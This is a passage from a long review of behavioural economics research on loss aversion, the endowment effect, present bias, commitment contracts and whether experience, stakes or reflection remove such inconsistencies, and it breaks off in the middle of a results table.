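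Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the gap came from people misunderstanding the task. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005), they combined precautions that other experimenters had used separately. People answered anonymously, and the pricing method rewarded honest answers. They also received extensive training and paid practice in the method. With these precautions, Plott and Zeiler found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs.

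If the procedures removed only confusion, the result would be a serious problem for loss aversion. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for lotteries under the same procedures, and showed that Plott and Zeiler's own unpublished lottery data contained one too. Plott and Zeiler replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that they had used the lotteries only as practice for the mugs, so people had priced the lotteries without any practice beforehand. They also pointed to a substantial number of irrational lottery prices in the new data, and denied having claimed that their procedures would remove every gap. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler later reported failing to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (2015).

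Even if the mug gap does disappear with training, this could have two explanations. The training may correct a misunderstanding, as the noise view predicts. Or someone who has spent an hour practising buying and selling may start to see the mug as something to trade and stop expecting to take it home. On the Kőszegi-Rabin model, selling it would then no longer feel like a loss. Isoni and colleagues similarly suggested that details such as where the mug is placed and how much the instructions stress buying and selling affect whether people perceive a loss. Plott and Zeiler replied that such details might instead make people like the mug more.

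### How large loss aversion is

In the published version of their review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. They estimated an average lambda of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two smaller reviews found lower values.

| Review | Evidence | Average lambda |
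|---|---|---|
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) | 19 estimates from 17 articles on mixed gambles, recalculated from the raw data | 1.31 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) | 109 estimates from 33 studies of how shoppers choose brands | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model |
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 607 estimates from 150 articles in many fields | 1.955 |

Some of the difference comes from what the reviewers counted. Neumann and Böckenholt looked only at shoppers, for whom a loss might mean a price rise on a favourite brand of coffee. Brown and colleagues accepted the value of lambda each article reported. Lukasz Walasek and his co-authors fitted one formula to all of the original choice data, with the same exponent for gains and losses.

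Many researchers let the exponent differ between gains and losses, which makes lambda depend on the unit of money. Suppose someone's exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and her lambda is 1.3 when a researcher records amounts in dollars. Losing $1 weighs 1.3 times as much as gaining $1, but losing $100 weighs 2.06 times as much as gaining $100. If the researcher had recorded the same choices in cents, lambda would compare a loss of one cent with a gain of one cent and would be 0.82, so the same person would no longer count as loss averse but as the opposite. Brown and colleagues found that, of the 302 estimates in the large review that use a curve with exponents, only 190 avoid this problem by using the same exponent for gains and losses.

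Averages also depend on how researchers treat extreme answers. In 85 cases where an article reported both the mean and median lambda of its participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high values pulled the mean up. Selective publication may also raise estimates, since Neumann and Böckenholt found lower loss aversion in unpublished studies. But it can't explain why Walasek and his co-authors got the lowest figure, because they used only published experiments.

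The average lambda is above 1 in all three reviews, which is good evidence that losses tend to weigh more than gains in the situations researchers have studied. The reviewers disagree about whether losses weigh about a third more or about twice as much. The evidence from single experiments is less consistent. Only six of the 19 estimates that Walasek and his co-authors recalculated were significantly above 1. The narrow interval in the large review describes uncertainty about the average, but lambda varies much more from one article to the next. Under the model in the 2021 version of that review, 95% of articles would have a typical lambda between about 0.9 and 3.8.

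### Who is loss averse

About half of the studies in the large review used people at universities, so the results may be misleading about everyone else. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses $1 on average, and with an alpha of 1, only someone with a lambda below 0.83 should take it. Sixty per cent of the adults took it, compared with 28% of a sample of students. The researchers also asked 87 experts to predict these figures. They were nearly right about the students (31%) but guessed only 30% for the general population. Only one in ten of the experts would have taken the gamble themselves.

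Researchers cannot distinguish a weak dislike of losses from a general love of risk using a single choice, so Chapman and colleagues estimated each person's alpha and lambda from 20 choices. A computer selected each question based on the person's earlier answers, starting from the assumption that the person was probably loss averse. The researchers classed 57% of the adults as loss tolerant (lambda below 1), compared with 32% of the students. Earlier researchers may have missed loss tolerance partly because they did not offer gambles that would reveal it. Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues reported a median lambda of 2.38 in a general population in 2011, but none of their 56 lotteries lost money on average.

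Carelessness can't explain why so many of the adults accepted the gamble. If people answered at random, about half would accept any gamble, including bad ones. But when the same adults could choose between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of $15 or nothing, only 39% gambled. Random answers would pull both figures towards 50%, yet the first is well above that and the second well below. The adults may also have minded losing less because they were betting with points the researchers had given them, but the students were given their points too, and most of them refused to bet.

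Loss-tolerant adults were also more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock. They had less money overall and held more of their savings in shares. The survey can't show which came first. People who care little about losses may take risks that end badly, but people who have just lost money may also gamble to win it back. Loss aversion was more common among people who did well on reasoning tests, which counts against the idea that it is simply a failure to work out the odds.

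On the non-standard preference view, a person's lambda should be the same on different days and in different tasks. Chapman and colleagues have fairly good evidence that it is stable across days. In another survey, people answered similar questions twice, about six months apart, and their lambdas had a correlation of 0.38, about the same as for attitudes to risk (0.41). Of those classed as loss tolerant the first time, 71% were classed that way again.

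The evidence that people's loss aversion is consistent across tasks is weaker. Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured students' loss aversion with both lotteries and transcription work, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.09. Measurement error lowers such correlations, but if both measures had a correlation of 0.38 between repeated tests, the true correlation would still be only about 0.24. The students' lambda from the lotteries also failed to predict how they would react when their expectations changed. Chapman and colleagues found that most adults showed an endowment effect, but its size was unrelated to their loss aversion over gambles. Other researchers have reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between the two, so the matter is not settled. If the weaker figures are right, people may have a stable attitude to losses in each kind of task but no general dislike of losing. It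 would then be hard to use the same lambda to explain both the price people put on a mug and their refusal of a bet.

### Inertia and other explanations

In *The loss of loss aversion* (2018), the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses do not, on the whole, have more impact than gains. They accept that people often stick with what they have, but attribute much of this to inertia. If someone offers to swap your pound coin for another one, you probably won't bother, even though you would lose nothing by swapping. In the usual experiments, keeping a mug and refusing a bet both mean leaving things as they are, so inertia and loss aversion predict the same choice.

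Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, makes a similar argument about the endowment effect, but thinks choices between risky bets may provide better evidence of loss aversion. Even there, he sees it as dependent on the circumstances, including whether the stakes are large enough to matter. Inertia also does not easily explain why 60% of adults in Chapman and colleagues' survey took a losing bet when they could have kept what they had.

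Kellen Mrkva, Eric Johnson and colleagues answered the critics in 2020 with data from more than 17,000 people. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, though it was weaker among people who knew more about the kind of choice they were making. They took this as support for the construction view, since people who know a subject well have less need to work out their preferences on the spot.

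The defence has only partly succeeded. Tal Zeif and Yechiam repeated the procedure in 2022 and also found loss aversion. But they found none for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 people, where they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. The replication database FORRT lists the outcome for *Moderating Loss Aversion*, by Mrkva and his colleagues, as mixed. Symmetry may matter because people judge amounts partly against the others they have seen. If a researcher offers gains of up to $20 and losses of up to $10, a $10 loss is the largest possible, while a $10 gain is middling. A person could then refuse to risk losing $10 to win $10 without any lasting dislike of losses.

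Gal and Rucker are therefore right that the mug experiments are poor evidence for a general law, and that loss aversion over small sums depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Their stronger claim, that losses carry no special weight, is harder to defend. It does not explain why some people who refuse favourable bets refuse them again months later, or why the students who disliked uncertain pay reacted more strongly when they came to expect $20.

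### A taste or a mistaken forecast

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler thought the endowment effect revealed what people want. They rejected the idea that it was a mistake which experience or training would remove, and called loss aversion one of the "fundamental characteristics of preferences". If losing £100 really hurts about twice as much as winning £100 pleases, a person who refuses the bet of £110 against £100 is avoiding something bad and has no mistake to correct.

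People make choices before they know how a loss will feel. In 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel about winning and losing in a gambling task, then measured how they actually felt. People expected a loss to affect them more than a gain of the same size. When they did lose, it affected them less than they had expected, apparently because they underestimated how quickly they would explain the loss away. On this evidence, people give losses extra weight largely because they mispredict how losing will feel.

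The sums were small, so the result may not apply to someone who loses a house or a pension. A person may also have reasons to avoid a loss that are unrelated to how long it hurts. She may need the £100 for rent, or may dread the outcome while the bet is open. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people accurately how others felt after losing. This should make people more willing to bet if they had misjudged how losing would feel, but not if they have a real distaste for losing.

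Even a real distaste for losses does not settle which bets a person should refuse. Suppose someone with a lambda of 1.955 can take the £110 bet 100 times. If she counts the gain or loss from each bet separately, each bet is worth −42.75 to her and she refuses them all. If she counts only the total at the end, the series is worth about +290, because she will probably finish ahead. Her dislike of losing is the same in both cases, but she gives up £500 on average by considering the bets one at a time. She might regard this as a mistake even if each loss would hurt as much as she expected.

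## Whether people reverse their plans as the moment arrives

People often sincerely plan to exercise, save or start an essay early, then drop the plan when the moment comes, although they have learned nothing new. The usual explanation, which belongs to the non-standard preference view, is that people give extra weight to whatever is happening now.

### Why constant discounting keeps a plan stable

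Under constant discounting, a person's ranking of two dated options, such as the one apple and the two, stays the same as both come closer, so she keeps to her plan. The weight she gives to tomorrow compared with today is δ (delta), which is 1/(1 + r) in Samuelson's formula, so something t days away has a weight of δ^t.

The beta-delta model, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and Laibson later applied to saving, changes one thing:

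U = u(x₀) + β × [δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …]

Beta (β) multiplies the value of every future outcome. If it is 1, the model reduces to constant discounting, and if it is below 1, the person has present bias.

Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort on the day it is done and brings 8 units of benefit the next day, for someone whose β is 0.7 and whose δ is 1.

1. A day ahead, both the cost and the return lie in the future. The task is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 to her, so she intends to do it.
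2. On the day, the cost is immediate and counts in full. The task is now worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so she puts it off.

Her weight on the return has not changed, but her weight on the cost has risen from 0.7 to 1. She carries out her plan only if 8β is greater than 6, so β must be above 0.75. Someone who is merely impatient never makes the plan, as the first row shows.

| Person | Value a day ahead | Value on the day | What she does |
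|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, δ = 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.4 | Never plans the task |
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | Plans it, then puts it off |
| β = 0.8, δ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Plans it and does it |

When δ is 1, a person abandons a planned task only if the effort it takes is worth more than β times its benefit. With a β of 0.9, she drops tasks that take effort worth between 90% and 100% of their benefit, and does the easier ones on time. A β slightly below 1 therefore matters mainly for tasks that are barely worth doing, unless she repeatedly puts off the same task.

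### People who foresee the reversal and people who don't

Whether she does that depends partly on what she expects of herself. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared two extremes in 1999. A naive person has present bias today but believes she won't have it tomorrow. On Monday, doing the task that day is worth −0.4 to her and doing it on Tuesday seems worth 1.4, so she waits. On Tuesday she makes the same comparison with Wednesday. She may never do the task, even though she intends every evening to do it the next day.

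A sophisticated person knows that she will face the same −0.4 on the day and would skip the task, so she has a reason to bind herself in advance. If she arranges to pay a fine of 0.5 on the spot for skipping the task, she will do it, because losing 0.4 is better than losing 0.5. Since she expects never to pay the fine, the arrangement is worth 1.4 to her the day before. The naive person sees no reason to make it, because she expects to do the task anyway.

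Commitment can harm people who see only part of the problem. Suppose the same person thinks her β is 0.73. She expects the task to be worth −0.16 on the day, so she chooses a fine of 0.2, thinking it will be enough. On the day, the task is worth −0.4 to her, so she pays the fine instead of doing it. Something like this may have happened in the Philippines, where the economist Anett John offered low-income people an instalment savings account and let them choose the savings plan and penalty. Average savings rose a great deal, but *When Commitment Fails* reports that 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too weak to hold them to their plans.

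People seem to recognise present bias more easily in others than in themselves. In an experiment involving tedious work, Fedyk asked participants to predict their own behaviour and that of the other participants. They expected the others to be present biased but showed almost no awareness of their own bias.

### Impatience, present bias and changed circumstances

A broken plan is not always a sign of present bias. Suppose a researcher asks someone to choose between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later, on three occasions:

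1. Today, she chooses between £10 today and £11 in a week.
2. Also today, she chooses between £10 in four weeks and £11 in five.
3. Four weeks later, she chooses between £10 on the spot and £11 in a week.

An impatient person takes £10 every time. A present-biased person takes £10, then £11, then £10, so she reverses her plan between the second choice and the third. Someone else may take £11 in both of today's choices but £10 four weeks later, because her car has broken down. She also reverses her plan, but her first two choices show no present bias. A person whose rent is due today may take £10 now and £11 in both of the other choices. Her first two choices look like present bias, yet she keeps to her plan. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz therefore argues that requiring people to stick to their plans has some intuitive appeal, but requiring their first two choices to match has none.

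Many older experiments made only the first two comparisons. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, made all three. At least half of his participants were time consistent, and a quarter of those gave answers that did not match across near and distant dates. About half of the people who reversed their plans had given matching answers beforehand, so present bias cannot explain their reversals, which came from some change in them or their situation.

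People may also be too optimistic about how much free time they will have. Someone who thinks next week will be quiet will schedule plenty of work for it, then cut back when it turns out as busy as this one. Her choices look just like present bias, but they come from a mistaken belief, so reminding her of her past choices should change her plans. Gibson and his co-authors used this difference in an experiment to separate the two explanations. Their results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Optimism would also explain why few people ask for commitment, since an optimist does not expect to need it.

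### Snacks, films and tedious work

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then unexpectedly let them choose again when the week came. The workers picked unhealthy snacks far more often on the day than they had in advance. The next year, Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman found that people choosing films were more likely to pick a serious one for a later evening than for the same night.

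Both results are in the direction expected from present bias. The snack experiment also shows that present bias is hard to isolate, because hunger affected choices too. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack even for the following week, when they might not be hungry. Part of the switch on the day may therefore come from appetite, which people predict badly.

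Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger controlled for more of this in *Working Over Time* (2013). They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at various exchange rates, with each task done in week 2 saving between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. They then had to carry out one of their allocations, picked at random. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so the tedium was always fresh in their minds. They received $100 in week 7 for completing the study, so working sooner did not get them paid sooner.

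The 80 people in the main analysis had planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2, but cut this to 24.1 when the week arrived. The researchers estimated a β of 0.888. Given that β and their estimate of how unpleasant people found the work, a person who had planned to split 50 tasks evenly would do about 21.5 in the first week and leave 28.5 for the second, putting off roughly three minutes of work.

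In allocating work, 56% of participants were present biased and 29% leaned the other way. If people were only changing their minds at random, the two groups should have been about the same size. Simple random error therefore does not explain the difference, though shared optimism about the coming week might.

### Why money gives a different answer

The same participants also divided $20 between earlier and later dates, and here they showed almost no present bias. Their β was 0.974. For payments three weeks apart, it was 0.988, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

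One reason is that money can be spent at any time. If an experimenter offers a high enough return for waiting, a participant should accept it and pay for tonight's dinner out of her savings. Her choice then reflects the interest rates available to her, not how much she wants dinner tonight. Participants can't save or borrow Greek transcription work as they can money.

Distrust also matters, because a payment today is certain and a promised one may not arrive. In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger compared two choices, in both of which the later payment was four-fifths as likely to arrive as the earlier one. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance, people favoured the earlier payment. When the chances were 50% and 40%, they became more patient. Apparent present bias can therefore reflect a preference for certainty. Uncertainty may also affect estimates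 of present bias for effort, since each allocation in the Berkeley experiment had only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain.

Present bias also depends on how soon the earliest payment arrives. In *How Soon is Now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela paid 494 people in Kenya through a mobile phone system that delivers money instantly. They estimated a β between 0.902 and 0.924 when the earliest payment arrived straight after the session, but found no present bias when it arrived at the end of the business day. A delay of a few hours seems to have been enough for people to stop treating the payment as immediate. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because Augenblick and his co-authors handed out cash in the laboratory and still found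 little present bias.

### How large present bias is

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided a budget of money or work between two dates, as in the Berkeley experiment. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The average was 0.95 after adjusting for the many estimates that came from the same study. A simpler average that gives precise estimates more weight was 0.99, because many of the most precise studies used money and found almost no present bias.

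The researchers then looked for selective reporting and found that less precise estimates tended to show more present bias. If everyone reported everything, imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions, so precision and β should be unrelated. Imai and his co-authors call the problem modest, but it was strongest in studies of effort, which supplied only 24 of the estimates. Two correction methods give a β of 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. A third, which extrapolates to a study with no sampling error, gives 0.99, which is no clear evidence of present bias. The review also supports the Kenyan result, since studies that paid the "immediate" money by the end of the session tended to find more present bias than those that paid it later in the day.

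A newer and broader review found stronger effects. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies and did not require any particular experimental design. (Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is another name for the beta-delta model.)

| Source | β for money | β for effort or other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.974 | 0.888 (effort) |
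| Imai and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort) |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 0.902 to 0.924, if paid at once | not measured |
| Cheung and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.750 (all rewards except money) |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.643 to 0.857, and Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting behind it. They report that present bias is weaker for effort than for rewards such as food, so differences in what people were choosing probably explain much of the gap between the two reviews. Someone with a β of 0.75 would be indifferent about the task that costs 6 and returns 8, but someone with a β of 0.9 would do it on time.

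If β is part of what a person wants, people with a low β in one kind of choice should tend to have a low β in others. In the Berkeley experiment, people's β for effort was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05). But in an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food, and the two were moderately correlated. The students' answers also predicted their drinking and their grades. The evidence that present bias is a general trait is mixed, as it is for loss aversion. Some of what these experiments measure may also come from difficulty comparing delayed outcomes rather than from taste.

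### Gym memberships and locked savings

In a 2006 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a monthly fee of more than $70 went to the gym 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though they could have paid $10 with a ten-visit pass.

A naive person would choose this contract because she expects to go more often than she will. A sophisticated one might choose it too, because once she has paid the fee, each visit is free, which makes her more likely to go. Members' later behaviour fits naivety better. Those on monthly contracts paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a full year. They also put off cancelling after they had stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier thought members were overconfident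 either about their self-control or about how efficiently they would organise their time, and attendance records can't easily separate the two.

In a study published the same year, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin looked for sophisticated people. With a bank in the Philippines, they designed an account that customers could not draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so someone with a β of 1 would gain nothing by locking up her money. Even so, 202 of the 710 customers offered the account (28%) opened one. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group.

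Before the offer, the researchers had asked customers about imaginary payments at different dates. Women who were more patient about distant payments than about near ones were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts. But these survey answers are a rough measure. According to Augenblick and colleagues, about 47% of the customers gave inconsistent answers, and only around 60% of the inconsistencies were toward present bias.

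### Whether people who choose commitment want it

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) challenges a common view among economists that demand for commitment is the clearest sign that people know about their present bias. Someone with stable plans, the argument goes, has no reason to pay for fewer options. In an experiment with 1,248 people at a gym, the researchers offered contracts that penalised going too seldom and had no financial upside. Many people accepted them, and exercise rose significantly. The researchers also offered contracts that penalised going too often, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

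It is hard to see how the same person could need both. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to noisy valuation and mistaken beliefs. Suppose a contract is really worth −£2 to everyone, but people's impressions of its value vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £4. About 31% of people will think it is worth having and sign up. People who underestimate its value can only decline it, so their errors don't cancel out the mistaken sign-ups, and random error produces demand where there should be none.

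Two further findings support this reading. People's time inconsistency was only weakly related to whether they took a contract. And when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, fewer wanted contracts, although the textbook model predicts that people who know they are inconsistent want more commitment than those who don't. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying them a fixed sum per visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

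The best reply comes from the Berkeley experiment. In week 4, participants could choose whether the draw would favour the allocation they were about to make or the one they would make a week later. When neither option cost anything, 59% chose commitment, favouring the earlier allocation. They had previously cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 among the others. The 59% figure alone could reflect near-random choice, but random errors in valuing commitment would not produce this link with what people had done two weeks earlier.

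The reply is weaker than it may seem, because few participants can have felt strongly about commitment. When it cost 25 cents, 91% turned it down, and when it came with a 25-cent bonus, 90% took it. Augenblick and his co-authors caution that their method may not have measured such small prices well, and that being able to postpone two or three minutes of tedium may be worth very little anyway. Together, the studies suggest that some people use commitment to deal with present bias, but that signing a contract is poor evidence about any one person. Noisy demand for contracts is not evidence against present bias itself, because people who are naive about their present bias still have it but want no contract.

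### Which self is right

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a person's welfare by her long-run preferences, with β set to 1. By this standard, the task with a burden of 6 and a benefit of 8 is worth 2 to her, and putting it off is a mistake. The argument for favoring her earlier plan is that only the task's nearness changes overnight. She would have said on any earlier day that she should do it, and she would be glad of the benefit the day after doing it.

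A defender of the acting self can answer that planning is easy for someone who doesn't have to do the work yet. The person at the desk knows how tired she is, and the planner had to guess. Planners can also be too strict. In 2006 Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked people to look back on their winter breaks from university. Soon afterwards, students tended to regret having done too little work, but alumni looking back over decades regretted having had too little fun. (An app trained only on momentary choices learns what the acting self wants.)

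Sugden rejects the assumption that either the self who plans or the self who later chooses must be the true one. On his view, a person can take responsibility for each choice as she makes it, even if her choices don't all follow from a single lasting ranking of her options. She may bind herself if she wants to, but nobody else has grounds to treat her plan as her real preference and her later choice as a lapse.

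Even without deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count, we can look for outcomes that she would prefer at every point in time. A single task has no such outcome, because doing it is worth 1.4 the day before and −0.4 on the day. Repeating the task changes this. Suppose the person with a β of 0.7 has the same task on Monday and Tuesday, and compares doing both with doing neither.

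- On Sunday, doing both is worth 0.7 × (2 + 2) = 2.8.
- On Monday, it is worth −6 + 0.7 × (8 − 6 + 8) = 1.
- On Tuesday, when Monday's return arrives, it is worth 8 − 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.6.
- On Wednesday, she receives 8 from Tuesday's task.

She therefore prefers doing both tasks to doing neither on all four days, including Monday, when the first task is due. On Monday she would like even more to skip that day's task and do only Tuesday's, which would be worth 1.4. But if she reasons the same way on Tuesday, she will do neither. A habit of keeping such plans can therefore serve her well at every moment, regardless of whether her earlier or later preference about a single task is right.

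## Whether experience, stakes, simpler tasks and reflection remove the inconsistencies

On the noise view, people's choices should become more consistent with practice, higher monetary stakes, easier tasks or a chance to reconsider. On the non-standard preference view, none of these changes should matter unless it also moves the reference point. The construction view makes no clear prediction, because someone who constructs a preference during an experiment may then keep it.

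### Traders and other experienced people

Much of the evidence on experience concerns the endowment effect. For a 2003 paper, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia at random, then offered to swap it for the other. Since chance decided who got which, about half should have swapped, whatever their tastes. A little under half of the dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did. Visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like dealers.

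List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested more than 375 people from a trading card market, using mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers do not deal in. Inexperienced consumers behaved as prospect theory predicts, while people with extensive trading experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts. List found that people learned mostly about selling, since experienced traders were more willing to part with what they had.

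On the noise view, traders have learned not to overvalue what they happen to hold. But comparing dealers with visitors cannot show that trading changed anyone, because people who hate parting with things are unlikely to become dealers. Dealers may also dislike losses as much as anyone else but expect to trade whatever they are given, as the shopkeeper expects to sell her stock. Campos-Mercade and colleagues' evidence that expectations move the reference point makes this second explanation more credible.

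Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard dealt with the selection problem in 2010 by assigning trading experience at random. In each of several rounds, participants received an everyday object and could swap it with someone else. One group was free to keep the object, but the other lost it unless they swapped. In a final round, everyone was free to choose. The first group was still reluctant to trade, but the group that had been made to trade no longer was.

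Engelmann and Hollard think that people avoid trading because they are unsure how a trade will go, and never find out because they avoid it. If so, the reluctance is neither a preference nor a misjudgement of the object. But people who have had to swap several times may also expect to swap again, and the experiment does not rule out that this change in expectations explains the results.

Professional experience does not always make people more consistent. In 2005, Michael Haigh and List offered favourable bets to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Some participants decided on one bet at a time and saw each result, while others decided on three at a time. Traders who saw each result staked less than those who decided on three bets at a time, as we would expect if they counted every loss separately. This difference was larger among traders than among students.

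Preference reversals become less common when people lose money by them. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that reversals became rare after an experimenter had used people's answers as a money pump a few times. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found a similar effect in 2003, and people in their study became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the riskier bet. They could have stopped their losses just as well by choosing that bet instead, so this is some evidence that their original choices had reflected what they wanted better than their prices had.

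### Larger stakes

In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic published a version of their experiment run at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers played for their own money. Many still chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Any unusual liking these gamblers had for long shots doesn't explain the mismatch, because it should have affected their choices as well as their prices.

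Game shows offer far larger sums. In a 2008 paper, Thierry Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of *Deal or No Deal*. A contestant owns a sealed case with an unknown prize, opens other cases to learn which prizes remain, and repeatedly decides whether to sell her case to a banker. Contestants took more risk after opening cases with large prizes, which lowered what they could expect to win, and also after unusually good luck. According to standard theory, the choice depends on the prizes still available, not on how the contestant reached that point.

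Professional golfers have long experience and play for large stakes. Every stroke adds one to a player's score, so a putt to finish a hole in the expected number of strokes (par) matters as much as a putt to finish in one fewer. In a 2011 paper, Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer examined more than 2.5 million putts and found that players holed putts for par about two percentage points more often than similar putts for one under par. Players seem to try harder to avoid going over par than to get under it.

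An inconsistency that survives high stakes may still be a mistake rather than a real preference. High stakes can rule out laziness as the cause, but money may not help people correct even a clear mistake. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems with right answers, including one that tested whether an irrelevant number swayed their estimates. They offered some of the students more than a month's income for answering correctly. The large payments made students spend about 40% longer on the problems but improved their answers very little or not at all.

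### Lotteries with the risk taken out

A person may know how much risk she likes and still find a lottery hard to value. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, isolated this difficulty by removing the risk and keeping everything else the same. He described each lottery as 100 boxes. If 10 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, opening one at random gives a 10% chance of $25. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100. Here that is $2.50 for certain, so any other valuation is a mistake.

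In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. On average, they overvalued the 10% and 25% lotteries and undervalued the 75% and 90% ones, as prospect theory predicts. The same pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors, which involve no risk, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from the correct value of the mirrors also departed further from the average payout of the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Describing the lotteries with four boxes instead of 100 did not remove the similarity. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory consists of mistakes, not tastes for risk.

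Critics think many participants did not understand the mirrors. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025), Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu report that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the typical participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

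Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose 80% of people value every mirror correctly and 20% pick a number at random between $0 and $25, so that the random answers average $12.50.

- For 10% of $25, the average valuation is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, which is too high.
- For 90% of $25, it is 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50, which is too low.

The median valuation is correct in both cases, so the two sides disagree about whether to use the mean or the median. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, shows that the pattern remains in the mean valuations even of people who made no comprehension errors. About 75% of these people's errors in valuing mirrors were in the direction of prospect theory, and those errors still predicted their valuations of lotteries. He also points out that the comprehension questions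 were meant to teach, and that people made fewer errors as they progressed. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replies that the question is how many people show the effect, which a mean can hide.

Oprea's figures do not rule out careless answering. Nine out of ten random guesses about the 10% mirror would be too high, and someone who guesses about mirrors probably guesses about lotteries too. For his own participants, it may not matter much whether they guessed from boredom or because the problem was hard, since neither kind of guess reveals a taste for risk, but the reason matters a great deal for older experiments, where people seem to have been less confused.

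*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanation more directly in a larger set of experiments, with about 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. Participants made simple choices instead of valuations. In the basic task, they chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about average payouts would take the sure sum half the time.

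In other tasks, the researchers divided the chance of winning by five for both options. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's choice, but people usually become more willing to take the riskier option. Economists call this the common ratio effect. The same effect appears in the two-stage game with prizes of $30 and $45. Each task also had a riskless version, in which people only had to work out which of two sums was larger.

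| Condition | Took the safe option, real gambles | Common ratio effect, real gambles | Took the "safe" option, no risk | Common ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People described the options after all their choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| People described the options before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Reminder that the riskless tasks had no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
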